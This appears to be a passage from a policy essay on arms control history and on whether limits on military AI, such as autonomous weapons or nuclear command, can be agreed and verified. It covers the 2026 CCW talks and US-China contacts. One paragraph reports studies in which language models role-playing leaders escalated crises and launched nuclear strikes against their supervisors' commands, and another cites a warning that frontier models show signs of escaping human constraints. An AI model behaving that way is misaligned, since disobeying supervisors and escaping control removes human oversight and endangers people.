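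A limit is easier to keep if it draws a clear line, if armed forces can obey it in combat, if states can see whether others are obeying, and if only a few states have to agree. The economist Thomas Schelling used the example of poison gas to explain why clear lines matter. Enemies can follow a rule of "no gas" without talking to each other, but a rule that allows "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom.

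Limits on bombing lacked such a line, and they broke down. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany each tried to avoid starting a campaign against the other's cities, but both bombed military targets. On 24 August 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany responded with the Blitz. Both governments had also refrained from using gas, and a navigation error could not have broken that limit.

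### Taboos

The political scientists Richard Price, who studied chemical weapons, and Nina Tannenwald, who studied nuclear ones, give more weight to taboos. Both argue that leaders rejected some weapons partly because they had come to see them as illegitimate. Tannenwald points out that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none.

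The best evidence for their view comes from bans that make little military sense. Police forces use expanding bullets because these bullets stop people more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Armies have mostly avoided them since an 1899 declaration banned them in war. Police may also use tear gas on rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use it as a weapon in battle.

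But taboos often fail when they are most needed. Japan and Syria used gas against people who could not retaliate with it, which suggests that fear of retaliation was much of the reason other states held back. In the 1930s almost all governments condemned the bombing of civilians, and some later did it on an enormous scale. Taboos cannot explain the naval treaty either, since nobody thought battleships were shameful.

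### Why inspections can make things worse

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare, even though it would save rivals a great deal of money, because inspections can make a state easier to attack. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. They find the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

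An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state has no reason to cheat in secret if:

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

Here d is the discount factor, λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the state can gain from the agreement, G is what the new weapon would be worth to the state compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss if cheating ends the agreement, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

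Suppose d is 0.9, λ is 0.1, S is 1 and k is 0.1. The rival then needs about a 21 percent chance of detecting an attempt in each period if the weapon is worth 4, and about a 65 percent chance if it is worth 8. If any inspection that gives more than a 50 percent chance of detection would expose the state to attack, the two sides can agree to limit the weapon worth 4 but not the one worth 8.

In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. Agreement is difficult because inspectors also pick up other information. This problem is greatest for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, and for states that keep other secrets in the same buildings.

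The theory explains why the powers limited battleships but not aircraft between the wars. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked whether states were keeping to a limit. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

It also offers an explanation of the Iraq War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein still obstructed inspections, especially of his palaces and of the office that had hidden the weapons. That office also protected him from assassination, and the CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

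Negotiators can sometimes agree on inspections that verify a treaty without exposing too many secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower checks. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The treaty eliminated a class of missiles and lasted until 2019, when it collapsed after Russian violations.

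### Testing the explanations

| Weapon and date of the limit | Military value | Clear line | Violations visible without inspectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922 | High | Yes | Yes | Lasted 14 years |
| Missile defences, 1972 | High if they worked | Mostly | Yes | Lasted 30 years |
| Use of gas, 1925 | Limited | Yes | Yes | Mostly held where the victim could retaliate |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Limited | Yes | Only when used | Still holds |
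| Projectiles from balloons, 1899 | Unknown at first | Yes | Yes | Failed in 1914 |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930 and 1936 | High | No | Yes | Failed within weeks of war |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Limited | Yes | No | The Soviet Union cheated in secret |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate | Yes | Only when used | Five members have left |
| Long-range nuclear weapons, 2011 | High | Yes, but complicated | Partly | Expired after 15 years |

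No single factor explains these results. Everyone could see submarines sinking merchant ships, but the rules limiting these attacks still collapsed, so visible violations aren't enough to make a limit hold. The ban on biological weapons was clear and covered weapons of doubtful value, but the Soviet Union still broke it when it could hide the violations.

Coe and Vaynman are most convincing about why states fail to sign agreements. They say less about why a limit breaks down in war. Scharre and Lamberth are more useful on that point because they ask whether forces can obey the limit. The two accounts are compatible, and *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a later version of Scharre and Lamberth's paper, cites Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

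Limits on highly valuable weapons lasted longest when they bound two to five states, applied in peacetime, and restricted numbers or types without abolishing the weapon. This pattern comes from only a handful of cases, and hindsight affects the ratings of military value.

Some sceptics think all of this is irrelevant because today's rivals do not want agreements. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States calls stable, and that this makes meaningful arms control impossible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder claim that checking compliance matters only once both sides are open to a deal, and that they do not seem to be now.

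The milder point is hard to dispute, but Trachtenberg's is too strong. The Soviet Union did not share American goals either, yet it signed treaties that it preferred to an unlimited arms race. An analysis in War on the Rocks also finds that arms control is possible when relations are tense.

### The objection that states give up only useless weapons

Many successful bans cover weapons that armies did not much want. Dasdan argues that chemical and biological weapons were unreliable and hard to control, which made restraint easier, whereas AI is extremely valuable to both armies and economies. If so, the ban on poison gas is poor evidence that states would give up a weapon that helps them win battles.

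The objection is partly circular. In 1915 generals hoped that gas would break the stalemate, and they learned only by using it that it would not. Gas remained somewhat useful after that, because the threat of it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their sight and breathing and make them shoot less accurately. A weapon can also seem useless because a ban stopped anyone from improving it.

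Battleships, intermediate-range missiles and nuclear weapons are better counterexamples than gas. Battleships were the main measure of naval power when states agreed to limit them in 1922. The intermediate-range missiles that the superpowers destroyed were modern and in working order. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, but nuclear weapons are also hard to build, and American protection gave some allies less reason to want them.

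Japan went furthest in giving up a useful weapon. Its armies used guns in large numbers in the late 1500s. After 1607 its new rulers took control of gunmaking and ordered so few guns that some gunsmiths turned to making swords. These limits lasted about 250 years, but Japan had no dangerous neighbours and few internal wars in that time. When American warships arrived in 1853, its coastal cannon were more than two centuries old, and it soon began to modernise its forces. Henry VIII of England, by contrast, restricted guns to the rich in 1523 and lifted the restriction 20 years later when he went to war with France.

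The Japanese case fits Dafoe's view that states that refuse an effective weapon eventually suffer for it in military competition. Unlike Japan in that case, the signatories of the naval treaty bound their main rivals as well as themselves, so none of them needed to be isolated to limit its weapons.

### Weapons that nobody built

Any list of cases leaves out many instances of restraint. A treaty leaves a public record, but an official's quiet decision to reject a proposed weapon may leave only a memo in a closed archive. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance who has studied technological restraint, warns that this can make restraint look rarer than it is.

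The neutron bomb was designed to kill people while leaving most buildings standing. The United States planned to deploy it in Europe in the late 1970s but halted the deployment, and no country has openly built such bombs in large numbers. The superpowers also cancelled anti-satellite weapons programmes in the 1980s without signing a treaty about them. Historians know about the neutron bomb partly because the public objected to the planned deployment. If governments had dropped these projects earlier and in secret, they might not appear in any list of abandoned weapons.

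However, a study of treaties also leaves out the weapons that states never tried to limit, which are most of the weapons they have built. Some abandoned projects ended because they failed or cost too much, rather than because states chose restraint. The record therefore shows that restraint is possible, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how often states achieve it.

### Which cases AI resembles

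AI as a whole is more like industrialisation than like any weapon. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states in the late 1800s could not have agreed to keep industry out of war, but they did try to limit some of its products, such as poison gas and submarines, with mixed results. Agreements about AI would likewise have to cover particular uses.

Target-recognition software resembles the aircraft of the 1930s, because civilian firms can supply much of what an army needs and outsiders cannot easily tell civilian from military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states that may want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Inspectors could measure neutrons from a warhead, but no comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. The huge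 data centres that train the largest models are hard to hide, as battleships were, but small drones do not depend on them.

The ban on blinding lasers is a more hopeful model for a narrow rule, such as one against autonomous weapons designed to hunt individual people. Like the laser ban, this rule could prohibit weapons based on their purpose and leave armies other ways to fight. The comparison would fail if these autonomous weapons proved much more effective than the alternatives, because blinding lasers never had such an advantage over dazzlers, which impair sight only temporarily.

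A rule that a person must approve every strike could fail as the submarine rules did. A drone that has to wait for approval over a jammed radio link is much like a submarine that has to surface before it fires. The rule would be easier to obey in combat if it let a person approve a strike before the link failed, as in Operation Spiderweb.

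## Whether limits on AI weapons can be agreed and checked

Rival states have limited battleships and missiles, so premise 5 needs a reason why AI weapons would be harder to limit. The states that lead in AI may refuse to sign any agreement. Even if they signed, outsiders might be unable to tell whether they were complying, because a weapon's ability to choose its own targets depends on software, which satellites cannot photograph.

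### From 2013 to a draft text

In 2013 the UN investigator Christof Heyns called for a pause in developing lethal autonomous robots, and the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold their first meeting on the subject in 2014. A formal group of government experts began work in 2017 and agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles in 2019. In 2021 the members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

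In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots. The wording meant that diplomats could write rules without first deciding whether to make them legally binding.

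From 2024 the group's Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" from session to session. Under the text, states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with the laws of war, for example because the user could not direct them at a military target. States would restrict other autonomous weapons, for instance by limiting the types of target and the area and duration of an attack.

All 128 members of the CCW accepted a version of this text in early September 2026, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was non-binding, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), and it was weaker than earlier drafts, after the United States and Russia had tried to delete central clauses.

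Supporters of a treaty can cite several large counts of states, which measure different kinds of support. Automated Decision Research has recorded 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in general. By September, 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, were ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, in the newsletter Spoiler Alert). The instrument could be voluntary, so a government could vote for the resolution without wanting a treaty.

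Support for a binding instrument is weaker among the countries that spoke most often at the experts' March session. Of these 26 countries, 13 wanted one, eight did not, and five had declared no position.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do next. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. A protocol is a binding addition to the CCW, like the ban on blinding lasers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted to go faster. Their plan provided for 25 days and a draft in 2027 (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026).

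In the week before the conference, two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting an agenda. Russia would accept an agenda only if observer organisations spoke at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". According to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), Russia was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. The United States objected to the Russian conditions, although it shared Russia's opposition to a treaty. The same dispute over speaking rights held up the main conference on its first day, and delegates did much of their bargaining behind closed doors.

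A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count by the middle of the conference. The legal news site Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

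The majority then gradually made concessions to keep Russia and the United States on board. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the fullest account. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but the news agencies reported the same result.

| When | Wording under discussion | What the majority had conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 | Nothing yet |
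| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | All the main parts of the proposal were open again |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | New rules only where appropriate |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The result might not be a protocol |
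| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Nothing settled about binding force |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No "negotiate" and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had sent no instructions to accept any negotiations. The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Under the final mandate, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting, and states will then decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

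The changes made that night were smaller than the table suggests. Even under Schialer's proposal, the members would have had to adopt the finished protocol by consensus, so Russia or the United States could have blocked it in 2028. The word "negotiate" would have required them to negotiate but not to reach agreement. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" is probably more serious, because the experts could now spend two years on a text that restates existing law. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, expects more, saying in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the work should clarify which weapons states can forbid and which they can only regulate.

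American diplomats opposed binding rules and preferred voluntary norms, which would leave the Pentagon free to rewrite its own rules. Russia also opposed binding rules, arguing that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Most of the other governments replied that those laws were not written for automated targeting. Israel, which already uses AI to recommend targets, opposed binding rules too.

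China and Ukraine were not among the five states that voted against the October resolution, but neither can be relied on to support strict limits. In papers for the expert group in 2018 and 2022, China accepted the idea of banning some autonomous weapons but described them very narrowly, for example as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could sign a ban on it and give up almost nothing. Ukraine needs drones that work under jamming. If it accepted strict limits while Russia refused them, it would be in the position premise 4 describes, holding back against an enemy that does not.

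### What one state can block, and the routes around it

Because the CCW decides by consensus, any of its 128 members can veto new rules and, as the quarrel about observers showed, the agenda as well. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold cites, argues that consensus in the CCW began as a goal and has become a requirement for any action. The CCW adopted its most recent protocol in 2003.

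The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a decision. Its resolutions are not binding, but it can start treaty negotiations or adopt a finished text for states to sign. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. The General Assembly adopted the treaty a few days later by a large majority.

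States can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN. The day before the Geneva conference stalled over procedure, Løvold reported that Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled partly on the 1997 landmine treaty. She said she would be very surprised if Russia and the United States accepted any legal limits within the CCW.

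Both routes avoid the veto, but neither binds a state that refuses to sign. The CCW's consensus rule is frustrating largely because states use it to block limits on their own weapons. A majority vote in Geneva would have produced a treaty sooner, but Russia and the United States would probably not have joined it.

Members of such a treaty could still stop their companies from selling parts for the banned weapons and refuse to take part in operations that use them. If enough members were American allies, the Pentagon would have to plan around their objections. The treaty might also make the weapons less acceptable, as supporters of the landmine ban hoped to do with mines. But for Poland and Finland, it would have the same defect as the landmine treaty they have just left, because Russia would not be in it. Such a treaty suits countries that do not face an armed rival outside it, including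 several of the seven states that proposed faster negotiations, such as New Zealand and Panama.

### Voluntary limits

Governments have made looser promises while the treaty talks dragged on. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive limits American forces whatever other countries do, so it is a real but mild case of a state restraining itself. The Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or other governments.

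In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. They promise, among other things, to test their military AI, to review whether it is lawful, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration has no inspectors, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

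The Netherlands and South Korea also began a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States, backed a list of principles at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the latest summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the document, and the United States and China did not. Countries have probably become less willing to make even general promises, since neither document required much of them.

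Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for arms control on AI, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They recommend confidence-building measures, which are meant to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. For example, two militaries might tell each other about tests in advance, or describe how they keep control of an autonomous ship near another navy. These measures cannot stop a state that wants an advantage, but they can help two states that would each hold back if they trusted the other, because each learns a little about what the other is doing.

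### Contacts between the United States and China

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was short and included no way to check compliance, but it was an understanding between the two leading contenders in AI on a limit to its military use.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments went further and set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military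 crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account of the talks, on which Stan's *‘Always under human control’: Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump* (2026) is based.

A channel for reporting incidents could help in a crisis. If an autonomous American drone boat fired on a Chinese ship by mistake, a quick call might persuade Chinese leaders that nobody had ordered the attack. But the Americans would first have to find out what the boat had done, and the Chinese would have to believe their account.

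Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On the same day, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on much the same subject.

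The understanding would be important if it required a person to approve each target, but an officer who switches on a weapon that then hunts by itself for six hours is also "involved" in the decision. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes it as a promise that AI will not launch major strikes on its own, and notes that neither side has explained how the promise will work. A promise about major strikes would not cover most of what drones do in Ukraine. Until the two governments define it, either could field almost any weapon on the scale of weaponization and claim to be keeping its word.

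Chinese officials appear to take some dangers of AI seriously for their own reasons. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about such risks in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

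The essay is not binding on anyone. Because it is about AI that its owners cannot control, it is better evidence that China might accept limits on the most advanced models, or on AI in nuclear command, than that China would give up autonomous drones.

### What inspectors could see

If the leading states agreed on a limit, they would have to define what it forbids, decide what would count as evidence of a violation, collect that evidence, and judge whether it was strong enough to act on. How hard this is depends mostly on whether the limit applies to objects or behaviour.

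Satellites can photograph warships, large aircraft and missile launchers. They can also find the largest data centres, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. Small drones are harder to count, because a workshop can assemble them indoors from parts that hobbyists also buy. During exercises, foreign observers can watch how a group of drones behaves and listen for radio traffic between the drones and their pilots. In wartime, armies recover crashed drones and can examine their processors and sometimes their software.

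None of this reliably shows how much a weapon can do without human control. A drone might have a camera, a small computer, a radio and software that requires an operator to confirm each target. Inspectors could examine it and correctly report that it complies with the rules. That night, an engineer could delete the confirmation step and send the new version to 10,000 drones. All of them could then choose and attack targets by themselves, but they would look the same as before.

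Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters it. Comparing fingerprints on surprise visits could catch a state that had already installed a forbidden version, but it could not stop a state from storing that version and installing it on the first day of a war. Inspectors also could not learn from a fingerprint what the approved software does. They would have to study the software itself, which could also show them how to fool it. Coe and Vaynman found this difficulty in arms control generally.

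Even with full access to a targeting model, two inspectors could disagree about whether it would ever attack without permission. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers are studying what goes on inside neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, but do not yet have methods that produce evidence all experts would accept.

It is not much easier to judge a weapon by what it does in combat. If a drone loses its radio link and then hits a truck, its operator may have chosen the truck beforehand, or the drone may have chosen it. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10 percent chance that a state is breaking a ban on letting machines choose targets. They would expect to see a strike like this with 80 percent probability if the state is cheating and 40 percent if it is not. After seeing one, they should put the chance of cheating at:

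(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18

These numbers are illustrative, but the problem is general. Few governments would abandon a treaty over an 18 percent chance that another state was cheating, and a state tempted to cheat would know this. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint lasts if each state can detect cheating soon enough, and ambiguous evidence delays detection.

An agreement could instead require armies to keep sealed records of who approved each strike, when, and on what information. Inspectors could check a sample of these records without understanding the software. If 5 percent of a state's strikes broke the rule, a random sample of 50 records would include at least one violation about 92 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92. However, a state could leave its illegal strikes out of the records, and inspectors would have to compare the records with craters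 and wreckage to notice. The method would work better against careless approval, because the records would show if an officer had approved 30 targets in a minute.

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that how hard a technology is to limit depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when the uses are hard to distinguish, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. Agreement is hardest when both are true, because states then have to allow intrusive inspections in the places where they have the most secrets to protect.

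Software that recognises targets is hard to limit because much the same methods help a drone find a tank and a delivery robot avoid a pedestrian, and because armies are building them into many of their systems. Large data centres are easy to find, but the same chips can train a translation program one week and a planning system for a military headquarters the next. An inspector who could tell the difference might also learn a company's commercial secrets. Fujimoto and Benz note that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. A state that accepted inspections would therefore have to impose them on firms that had not signed the agreement.

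### Four kinds of limit

A limit that is hard to check can still last if nobody gains much by breaking it, as the ban on blinding lasers has. If a state could gain a lot by breaking it, the limit needs much better inspections. Proposed limits on AI weapons differ widely in how easy they are to check and how much a state would gain by breaking them.

States would be tempted to break a general ban on autonomous weapons wherever jamming often cuts weapons off from their operators, and inspectors could seldom tell a banned weapon from a permitted one. The ban would also need to exempt the automatic guns that defend ships and bases, because most navies would refuse to give them up. A state could then develop banned software while claiming it was for these guns. States would be less tempted to break a narrower ban on weapons that hunt individual people, because armies would have other ways to attack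 soldiers. But compliance would be no easier to check before a weapon was used, since a drone that recognises vehicles may need only new training data to recognise people.

A rule requiring human control would let armies keep their drones as long as a person chose or approved the targets. Armies would gain more from cheating under a stricter rule. If operators may approve a target before the radio link fails, an army that cheats mostly saves staff and a little time. If they must stay in contact until impact, an army that cheats can carry out every strike that jamming would have prevented. Inspectors would have to rely on records in either case, so a lenient rule that armies can follow in combat is likely to restrain them more than a strict one.

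States could limit the number of weapons without agreeing on how autonomous they may be, though the permitted weapons could still select their own targets. Two navies, for example, could agree on how many uncrewed warships above a certain size each may have, and satellites could count most of them. A navy allowed 100 that secretly built five more would gain little, and building more would make detection more likely. This method would not work for small drones. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program alone is meant to buy about 340,000 in two years, and a country with a large electronics industry could hide a similar number in civilian production.

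A rule that people must decide on any use of nuclear weapons is the hardest to check, because no nuclear power would let foreigners inspect its command system, but it is also the rule states have the least reason to break. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear attack. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, models launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands. Role-play is weak evidence about how a purpose-built system would behave, but these results give governments a good reason not to let AI make the decision.

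The rule does not cover the warnings that inform a president's decision. The Pentagon's plan to connect its forces' data, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, uses AI to interpret incoming information and includes nuclear command and communications. A president could therefore make the final decision and still depend on software to learn that an attack had begun. If the software was wrong and the president had ten minutes to decide, human control would offer little protection. A fuller rule would also require people to confirm the warning from independent sources.

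| Limit | What outsiders could check | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| General ban on autonomous weapons | Little before use, and ambiguous evidence afterwards | High where jamming is common |
| Human-control rule | Records of approvals, if they are complete | Small under a lenient rule, high under a strict one |
| Limit on numbers of large uncrewed ships or aircraft | Most of what matters | Small for a few extra, larger for many |
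| Limit on numbers of small drones | Very little | High if a state hides many |
| Human decision on nuclear use | Almost nothing | Small, unless a state fears losing its ability to retaliate |

Premise 5 therefore looks strong when applied to a general ban. States could not easily check compliance, many would be tempted to break the ban, and in Geneva the United States and Russia would not promise to negotiate one. The premise looks weak for nuclear command, where the American and Chinese leaders affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so without inspectors because neither side had much to gain by violating that principle.

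The claim that weaponization is inevitable is least settled for large uncrewed ships and aircraft. A limit on their numbers would resemble the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and could be checked with existing technology. The main obstacle is that the navies concerned would have to want a limit, and the American and Chinese navies have less reason to want one while each hopes to gain an advantage from such ships.

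## How belief in an inevitable race affects the race

Governments act on predictions about war, so a government that thinks a race will happen anyway is less likely to seek limits on AI weapons. People who call the race inevitable usually ignore this effect. They treat their prediction like an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, which has no effect on whether the eclipse happens.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief makes people act in a way that makes it true. One of Merton's examples was a sound bank. Depositors who hear that it is about to fail rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Two states that would both prefer not to build a weapon could start an arms race in a similar way:

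1. State A hears that state B is bound to build the weapon, although B has not decided to.
2. A builds it first, for fear of being caught without it.
3. B can see A's weapons but not A's reasons, and concludes that A is hostile.
4. B builds the weapon too.
5. A takes B's weapons as proof that the prediction was right.

Belief in an inevitable race can lead a state to arm in the assurance game, where a state holds back if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to hold back as to arm. Suppose state A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that state B will hold back, and a series of alarming speeches lowers that estimate to 45 percent. A now arms, although B has done nothing new. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the speeches would make no difference, because A would arm whatever it expected B to do.

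Predicting a race can also help to prevent it. The 2015 open letter warned of a race so that governments would stop it. A government has a reason to negotiate limits if it expects a race without them, but not if it expects a race whatever it does.

### Research on race language

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as the risks of an actual race. They accepted that the language reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals. But they warned that it could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeats their worry that developers in a hurry will treat ethical concerns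 as obstacles. These are arguments about possible effects rather than measured ones.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, arguing that the story of an American-Chinese race for dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that gives the reason: a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. Rendall and colleagues add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story takes hold.

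Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, notes that China's main plan for AI is mostly about spreading AI through industry and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that the Chinese government is racing to build superhuman AI, but it is weak evidence about weapons, which the Chinese military could develop without such a race.

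The White House's AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. According to the article, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai told the American researcher Samm Sacks that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark isn't enough to show how common the problem is, but it is an example of how talk in one country could weaken supporters of restraint in another.

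*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) studies how officials and companies use the race to argue against regulation. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by American states, and supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. In its advice to the White House that year, OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

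Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, if the rules slow innovation, and if moving faster makes the country safer overall. On the first point, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. On the second, he cites research on environmental regulation, which generally found small effects on competitiveness. On the third, he expects weaker rules to help people who want to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and later to make advanced AI harder to control.

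His first point can support either side, because if a rival can catch up within months, a lead is worth less but a short delay is also enough to lose it. The environmental research is only an analogy. Abiri does show that politicians and companies often make the argument, but they do not always win with it, as when Congress did not enact the moratorium.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was moving far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to American cities. The fear had a real basis, since the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also encouraged the belief.

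American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated how many missiles would follow. The figures below come from a 1968 review by CIA official Howard Stoertz, released in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970).

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
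| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in operation, which was still somewhat high |

The analysts knew a good deal about the missile because they could track test flights and photograph the test range, but they knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was making. They would have preferred not to give numbers, but American defence planners needed them. They reasoned that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none, and assumed Soviet leaders would build quickly because they could and because missiles would be so useful to them.

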